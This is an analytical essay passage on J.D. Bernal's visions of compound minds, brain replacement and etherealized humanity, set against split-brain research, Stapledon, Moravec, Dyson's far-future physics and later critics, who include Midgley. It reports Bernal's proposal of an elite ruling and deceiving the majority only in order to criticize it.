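Medicine provides two rough tests of the idea that sparse connections keep minds individual. In one, surgeons treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. In experiments from the 1960s onwards, patients who had had this operation could name a picture shown on their right, because the left half of the brain, which controls speech, receives images from that side. When the picture was on their left, they often said they had seen nothing,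 although their left hand could pick out the matching object. Roger Sperry, who led this research, wrote of "two separate spheres of consciousness". Sotala and Valpola accept Sperry's interpretation and describe joining brains as the same operation in reverse.

Researchers now disagree about how many minds a split-brain patient has. In 2017 the psychologist Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients. Both could report that something had appeared on either side, and where, using either hand or speech, but they could not compare a shape on the left with one on the right. Pinto's group concluded that the operation had divided perception but left one conscious person. Lukas Volz and Michael Gazzaniga, one of the original researchers, replied that the halves of the brain may cue each other, for instance when one half notices a movement the other has started. Some deeper connections in the brain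 also survive the surgery.

A 2025 brain-scanning study by Tyler Santander and colleagues gives more direct evidence about the density of connections. Completely cutting the bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain greatly reduced their coordination, but coordination looked close to normal in a patient who had kept about one centimetre of fibres at the back of the bundle. The whole bundle is about ten centimetres long, so if its fibres were evenly spread, that remnant would contain about 20 million, or one for every 800 cells in the cortex. If such a sparse link can keep two halves working together, low density alone will not guarantee that linked minds stay individual.

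The other test of Bernal's idea is the case of Krista and Tatiana Hogan, sisters born in Canada in 2006 who are joined at the head. A bridge of tissue connects their thalami, which relay signals from most of the senses. Their family and doctors report that one twin can sense what the other sees, and that one can taste what the other eats. They also have different temperaments and tastes in food. Most of the public evidence consists of family accounts and filmed demonstrations, with little controlled testing, and philosophers disagree about whether the twins ever share a single experience or have two similar ones. Danaher and Petersen mention Chang and Eng Bunker, conjoined brothers of the nineteenth century with very different personalities, but they were joined at the chest and had separate brains, so their case doesn't test Bernal's idea.

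The Hogans are the best living support for Bernal's claim that linked minds keep "a certain individuality", though they also suggest a different reason for it. Each sister has a whole brain, capable of running a life by itself, whereas the halves of one brain have always shared a body and a single set of habits. Having a complete brain may protect a person's individuality more than having few connections to someone else's brain. The members of Bernal's compound minds would have complete brains too, at least at first, but they would join as adults, while the Hogans have never known life without the link.

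### Stapledon's group minds

The English novelist and philosopher Olaf Stapledon (1886–1950) explored these questions at much greater length. His *Last and First Men* (1930) follows eighteen human species over two billion years. Its Martians are clouds of microscopic units that hold together by exchanging something like radio signals. Each cloud is usually one individual, but the whole species acts as a single mind for certain purposes, including the invasion of Earth. The last human species is telepathic, and its members occasionally wake as one "racial" mind before returning to separate lives. In both cases members can give up their individuality and later regain it, a possibility Bernal didn't consider.

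*Star Maker* (1937) opens with a man thinking about his marriage, in which two people who sometimes quarrel have become "one larger, more conscious life than either alone". He calls it a "delicate balance of dependence and independence", which would also describe Bernal's equilibrium well. The man then travels through the universe and merges with one alien mind after another. Canavan (2016) observes in *A Dread Mystery, Compelling Adoration* that the narrator stays recognizably human even as part of an immense group mind.

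The worlds he visits balance individual and community in different ways. Canavan describes colonies of starfish-like beings for whom community is a biological fact, and whose most daring utopian dream is to be an individual, alone. On another planet each mind belongs to a flock of birds, and two flocks that come too close merge unpredictably and can't separate again. Stapledon's ideal was a partnership between an artistic, mystical fish-like species and a practical spider-like species that was good with tools. SF Encyclopedia's *Stapledon, Olaf* calls it his most detailed metaphor for "true community". The partnership resembles the division of labour in Bernal's complex mind, except that neither partner is in charge.

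Stapledon knew Bernal's essay by 1937. SF Encyclopedia's *Bernal, J D* says that the preface to *Star Maker* acknowledges its influence, but Stapledon credits Bernal's "fascinating little book" only with "certain ideas about artificial planets" and doesn't mention group minds. He could have reached that idea independently, since his *A Modern Theory of Ethics*, published in the same year as Bernal's essay, already held that individuals need a community in order to fulfil themselves. Radio was also new, and any writer of the 1920s might have used it to connect minds. A letter or notebook showing that Stapledon had read Bernal before he invented the Martians would strengthen the case for influence, but without one the resemblance is only suggestive.

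### The hive mind

Later fiction made the group mind frightening. The best-known example is the Borg of *Star Trek*, introduced in 1989, who capture people, fit them with machinery and absorb them into a collective that leaves them no will of their own. Like the people in Bernal's future, the Borg have bodies full of artificial parts and minds in constant contact. But the members of Bernal's compound minds keep developing as individuals, and he presents the link between them as an outgrowth of co-operation, whereas the Borg use force. He does not say, however, whether a person could refuse to join, or could leave after joining.

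Danaher and Petersen imagine a Borg-like collective that arrives on Earth and lets each person choose whether to join, rather than forcing them. They argue that accepting might be reasonable. This answers the objection about consent to joining, but it doesn't help someone who later wants to leave a narrow hivemind, because by then they no longer exist as a separate person.

Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) is closer to Bernal's idea. Its Tines are dog-like animals that think in packs of four or more, exchanging thoughts by sound, and each pack is one person. A pack can replace a lost member and remain more or less the same person, although every newcomer changes its character a little. Bernal's compound mind of 100 would replace a member every five years.

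## Artificial brains, radiation and the successors of humanity

After describing the compound mind, Bernal writes that this is "perhaps far enough", but then asks why anyone should stop before imagination runs out. In the last pages of his chapter on the body, he imagines taking apart the brain itself.

Bernal begins with artificial life. He expects people to make living matter, but thinks this would be unimportant in itself, because the simplest life hardly differs from lifeless matter and would need ages to evolve into anything more. Instead of waiting, his future humans would design living material to order, with a thousand substances to choose from where nature had one, and use it as freely as people now use metal. He adds that artificial life would serve human purposes, and that people would let it evolve freely only in experiments.

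Inside the brain, this material would gradually take over what Bernal calls "inferior functions", such as reflexes and memory. It is strange to call memory inferior, since two paragraphs earlier he relied on it to carry dying members of a compound mind into the common stock. Artificial storage would solve the problem of fitting thousands of dead people's memories into a hundred living brains, but what survived of those people would then be in the part of the mind that Bernal ranks lowest.

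Next the brain separates into groups of cells, or even single cells, with complicated connections across a considerable space. It can no longer move about, but this hardly matters because its senses already work at a distance. The advantage, Bernal writes, is that every part "would now be accessible" for repair or replacement, giving "a practical eternity of existence". This is the wording of the 1970 edition. An online transcription prints "not" instead of "now", which reverses the meaning, and later writers have copied the mistake.

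The human inheritance dwindles until it has "effectively" disappeared, perhaps surviving as "some curious relic". The new life has "none of the substance and all the spirit of the old". By this point the restriction on artificial life means very little, because the beings who were supposed to control the material are now made of it. Bernal doesn't remark on this. He thinks the change would be as important as the first appearance of life on Earth and might be just as gradual.

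### One cell at a time

Bernal's only argument that anyone would survive the process is that replacing "a previously organic brain-cell by a synthetic apparatus" would not break the continuity of consciousness. This is easy to accept for a single cell, since people lose nerve cells throughout their lives without noticing, but his argument requires it to be true of every cell replaced, including the last.

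The roboticist Hans Moravec (1986) described such an operation in detail in *Dualism Through Reductionism*. A robot surgeon opens a conscious patient's skull, examines a clump of about 100 nerve cells and writes a program that behaves as they do. The patient holds a button that switches between the cells and the program. If pressing it makes no difference, the surgeon removes the clump and starts on the next. Eventually a computer is doing all the thinking, and the patient has never lost consciousness. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, or 860 million clumps. At one minute each, the operation would take more than 1,600 years. Bernal's mechanized man could spread the work over a life of 300 years, but would still have to replace nine cells every second.

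Moravec expects critics to say that the result is a new person who wrongly believes he is the old one. He answers that a person is a pattern and a process, and "the rest is mere jelly". This is again a dispute about personal identity. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) notes a different objection, the philosopher John Searle's argument that conscious experience could fade as the brain is gradually replaced.

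The usual reply is that if each artificial part sends exactly the signals the old cells would have sent, the rest of the brain works as before, and the patient still says that colours look bright and toothache hurts. If experience were fading, the patient would be badly wrong about it and unable to find out, which is hard to believe but not impossible. Moravec's button can't show whether experience is fading, because it tests only what the patient reports, and the surgeon designed the program to produce the same reports.

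Sandberg and Bostrom also mention a thought experiment by Parfit in which small physical changes turn one person into someone plainly different, so continuity at every step doesn't guarantee that the same person exists at the end. This problem is less damaging to Bernal than to Moravec, since Bernal expected the human inheritance to disappear.

Sandberg and Bostrom write about whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain and building a software model that behaves the same way. They doubt that gradual replacement would come first, because it requires scanning a living brain while connecting new parts to it at a scale below a thousandth of a millimetre. Anyone able to do that could already scan a brain by taking it apart. They write that the idea of emulation can "perhaps" be traced back to Bernal, and they quote his passage on replacement, including its misprint. The credit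 is generous, because Bernal never proposed copying a brain into software and wanted the new parts to improve on the originals rather than reproduce them.

Moravec's essay is closer to Bernal in spirit but doesn't mention him. Moravec predicts that minds will trade memories until "larger, communal egos" replace individuals, and that the ancestral individual's heritage will be "nibbled away". He also thinks superintelligent machines will overtake human beings who don't make the change, which is a reason for making it that Bernal never had.

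### A cloud that thinks

In Bernal's last stage, humanity becomes "completely etherealized". It loses its "close-knit organism" and becomes "masses of atoms in space communicating by radiation", perhaps finally turning into light. In the same sentence, Bernal writes that consciousness itself "may end or vanish" in such a humanity. He doesn't promise that minds will survive at all, though readers can easily take the passage as a promise that they will live on as radiation.

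In *Time Without End*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1979) asked whether something like the first part of this stage could work. He wrote that the answer depended on whether consciousness is a matter of substance or of structure. If a copy of his brain made of different materials would not think it was him, then life needs flesh, warmth and liquid water, and must end when the energy for them runs out. Dyson couldn't prove otherwise but, calling himself a "philosophical optimist", assumed that consciousness is a matter of structure.

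Life could then move into whatever material suited it. Dyson's example came from *The Black Cloud* (1957), a novel by the astronomer Fred Hoyle in which an intelligent cloud of interstellar gas drifts into the solar system and blocks the sunlight. Dyson imagined a large cloud of dust grains, some with positive and some with negative charges, organizing itself by electromagnetic forces. He chose dust because, under the theory of black holes he favoured, human-sized objects would eventually collapse and disappear, while small enough grains would last forever. He admitted that nobody could say how such a cloud would stay alive, but added that nobody could have imagined a living cell without having seen one.

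The parts of Dyson's cloud, like Bernal's atoms, would signal to each other by radiation. A widely spread cloud would think slowly because its signals would take a long time to arrive, but this needn't matter to a being with unlimited time.

### Making thoughts cheaper

To estimate how much energy such a mind would need, Dyson started with a person, who gives off about 200 watts of heat at roughly 300 kelvin (27 °C). He took a moment of awareness to last one second, so each moment uses about 200 joules. Dividing by the temperature gives about 0.67 joules per kelvin of entropy, a measure of disorder that physicists can also express in bits. One bit equals about 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, so the moment corresponds to roughly 7 × 10²² bits, which Dyson rounded to 10²³.

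This is much more than the content of a thought, because it counts all the heat from the body, and the brain produces only about a tenth of that. But Dyson only needed the number of bits per moment to stay fixed, because the energy needed for each bit falls with temperature. He also assumed that a colder copy of a creature would live proportionally more slowly while feeling no different. This hypothesis has no experimental support. The table shows what it would mean for one person.

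| Temperature | Length of one moment | Energy per moment | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 kelvin | 1 second | 200 joules | 200 watts |
| 30 kelvin | 10 seconds | 20 joules | 2 watts |
| 3 kelvin (about as cold as space today) | 100 seconds | 2 joules | 0.02 watts |

Life can't continue forever by cooling alone. A colder creature produces less heat, but its ability to radiate heat falls even faster, so below a certain temperature it can't radiate heat as fast as it produces it. Dyson's solution was for the creature to hibernate, thinking in short bursts and then sleeping while it radiated the accumulated heat. It would sleep for a growing share of the time as the universe cooled.

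In his worked example, total experienced time grows as the fourth root of the age of the universe. It doubles each time the universe becomes sixteen times older, so it grows without limit. Power use falls so quickly that the energy needed for all future time is finite. For a society as complex as humanity in the 1970s, he estimated that this energy is about what the Sun radiates in eight hours.

Dyson assumed that the expansion of the universe would not speed up. In 1998 astronomers reported that it was, and a year later the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman replied to him in *Life, the Universe, and Nothing*. A universe whose expansion accelerates steadily forever has a faint glow that never cools below a fixed temperature, about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. Dyson's plan requires each thought to use less energy than the last. Once the temperature stops falling, the energy needed for each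 thought stops falling too, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts.

Krauss and Starkman argued that the plan would fail even without acceleration. A finite system can change its energy only in steps of a certain size, so it cannot cool and keep thinking forever, and the alarm clock that wakes the sleepers also uses energy. Dyson later accepted this for digital life, which stores information in separate states, but thought that analog life might avoid this limit by using quantities that vary continuously, such as the distances between the grains of a growing cloud.

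The temperature limit applies to both kinds of life, so if the acceleration continues unchanged, Dyson's answer is wrong. In 2024 and 2025 the DESI survey of galaxies found hints that the acceleration may be weakening. If the acceleration eventually stopped, the dispute over analog life would matter again. Bernal needed much less than Dyson because he wrote only of "a practical eternity", which can end.

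### Could a mind be made of light?

Atoms that communicate by radiation can stay near one another, and a signal can change them in a way that lasts until the next signal arrives. Light is much less suitable for a mind. A mind needs parts that affect one another, but two ordinary beams that cross in empty space pass through each other almost unchanged. Light also can't stay in one place. It travels at 300,000 kilometres a second, and any pattern in it spreads out unless something turns it back.

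Mirrors or gas could keep the light in place and let one beam influence another, but then matter would store the memories, much as in Dyson's cloud. Gravity is the other possible way to confine the light. In 1955 the physicist John Wheeler calculated that enough light could hold itself together by its own gravity, forming an object he called a geon. The smallest geon his theory could describe would have the mass of several hundred thousand Suns. Later work suggested that geons would be unstable, and even a stable one would have no obvious way to think.

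Dyson considered a future with nothing but radiation, which would follow if all matter eventually decayed, but he thought such decay implausible. Experiments have since shown that protons, one of the building blocks of atoms, last longer than about 10³⁴ years on average, if they decay at all. In that future, only light would remain after every mind had gone. The "may end or vanish" part of Bernal's sentence is therefore better supported than the rest.

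### The altered tenth

Bernal didn't expect everyone to take this path. In his chapter on the devil, he admits that readers may find the bodily changes distasteful and says he felt the same when he imagined them. If neither the "humanizers" nor the "mechanizers" win the argument, humanity may divide in two, an outcome he calls dimorphism. One part would develop "a fully-balanced humanity", while the other went "groping unsteadily beyond it".

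In his last chapter, Bernal expects scientists, technicians and people who think like them, perhaps ten per cent of the world's population, to separate from the rest. He says that evolution rarely transforms a whole population, and that more fish stayed in the sea than ever left it. Scientific bodies would officially be only advisers, but real power would pass to them. Psychology would help them keep the majority in "a perfect docility under the appearance of perfect freedom". If the majority ever realized what had happened, they would be too late to stop it.

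If the Earth does not have room for both altered and unaltered humans, Bernal expects the altered ones, acting in self-defence, to "reduce the numbers of the others" until those who remain cause them no serious inconvenience. But the altered humans may already have left for space. The old humanity would then keep the Earth as "a human zoo", managed so intelligently that its inhabitants never suspect they are there for observation and experiment, an arrangement Bernal says should please both sides.

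The appeal to self-defence is very weak. Bernal names no threat that ordinary people would pose, and inconvenience does not justify killing people or preventing them from having children. On his own assumptions, the altered humans could live almost anywhere, so they would have little need to compete for the Earth. The human zoo fits his scheme better, but it depends on permanently deceiving nine-tenths of humanity. He describes both outcomes so calmly that it is hard to tell how much of the passage is ironic.

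He also gives reasons why the split might not happen. Earlier aristocracies either fell or saw their advantages spread to everyone else. Modern laboratories need more and more outside workers. Science also needs talented recruits, and because nobody can tell which baby will become a genius, scientists have an interest in educating everybody. Above all, scientists feel that they belong to humanity, and the idea of abandoning it would shock them, though Bernal writes, "Their curiosity and its effects may be stronger than their humanity." He thought these obstacles would weaken as scientific institutions became richer and more independent, and perhaps even became the government of a future Soviet state.

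A compound mind of living brains needs new people whenever its members die, which gives it a practical reason to care about the people on Earth. Gradually replacing the brains with replaceable synthetic parts would remove that reason, although Bernal doesn't make the connection.

### Bernal's readers

Dyson gave the third Bernal Lecture at Birkbeck College on 16 May 1972 and said that Bernal's essay had "deeply influenced" his ideas. He took from it the colonization of space and the possible division of humanity into two species, which he thought could happen peacefully if people were widely scattered. He left out the zoo and the reduction in numbers, and did not discuss group minds. He applied Bernal's closing words about "an end or a beginning" to trees designed to grow on comets and spread life through the galaxy.

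Dyson ends the lecture by disagreeing with Bernal about how to deal with the devil, human irrationality. Bernal hoped to defeat it through socialist organization and applied psychology. Dyson preferred to rely on old virtues such as courage and common sense, and wanted to preserve them unchanged for centuries. He also disliked uniformity. McCray (2015), in *The Pipe Dreams of Physicists*, quotes his complaint to the space-colony designer Gerard O'Neill that "standardized prefab communities" had a bureaucratic quality that repelled him.

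Transhumanists want to use technology to take human life and abilities beyond their present limits, and some of them discovered Bernal late. Davis (2001), in *JD Bernal*, told an online group called the extropians that he had "stumbled upon" the essay by working back from Dyson through Stapledon, and called it "very extropian". Davis recognized extropian ideas in the essay, but his post doesn't show that it influenced the group. The next day Fehlinger (2001), in *Re: JD Bernal*, replied with a passage from *Profiles of the Future* by the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. Clarke wrote that Bernal was "probably" the first person to suggest that humans might combine with machines, and wondered what Bernal now thought of his "youthful indiscretion".

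Clarke had therefore read the essay several years before he published the novel *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). The novel's aliens move first their brains and then only their thoughts into machines, and finally become "creatures of radiation". This sequence is so close to Bernal's that influence seems likely, though in his remarks on the essay Clarke credits it only with the combination of human and machine. His aliens also keep their minds and purposes, which Bernal's etherealized humanity may not. In *Galactic gadgetry* (1995), a book review in Times Higher Education, Clarke called Bernal's essay the "most remarkable and far-seeing" of its series and said it had inspired "legions" of science-fiction writers.

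In *Science as Salvation* (1992), the philosopher Mary Midgley criticized Bernal, Dyson and others for presenting religious hopes, such as immortality for the intellect, as scientific predictions, and for their contempt for the body. Her criticism fits Bernal's "practical eternity" and his description of limbs as parasites. It also fits Dyson in part, though he openly said that he was mixing knowledge with values. It fits the radiation passage less well, because Bernal says there that consciousness may vanish at the end, which hardly amounts to salvation.

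*Posthumanism and Transhumanism in Last and First Men by Olaf Stapledon* (Boyarkina, 2025) places Bernal among the founders of transhumanism. It follows the historian Hava Tirosh-Samuelson in tracing some of the movement's ideas to Haldane, Bernal and Aldous Huxley, decades before Julian Huxley coined the term in 1957. Boyarkina also says that Stapledon's diaries hint at Bernal's influence, but this passing mention doesn't establish when Stapledon read Bernal's essay.

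Boyarkina focuses mainly on Stapledon's Fourth Men, giant brains that depend on machinery and care no more for ordinary people than for "material in a test-tube". They resemble Bernal's altered minority more closely than the artificial intelligence to which Boyarkina compares them, since human beings made them from living tissue. They have intellect but no love or compassion, and they eventually find that a larger brain is not enough even for the deeper intellectual problems.
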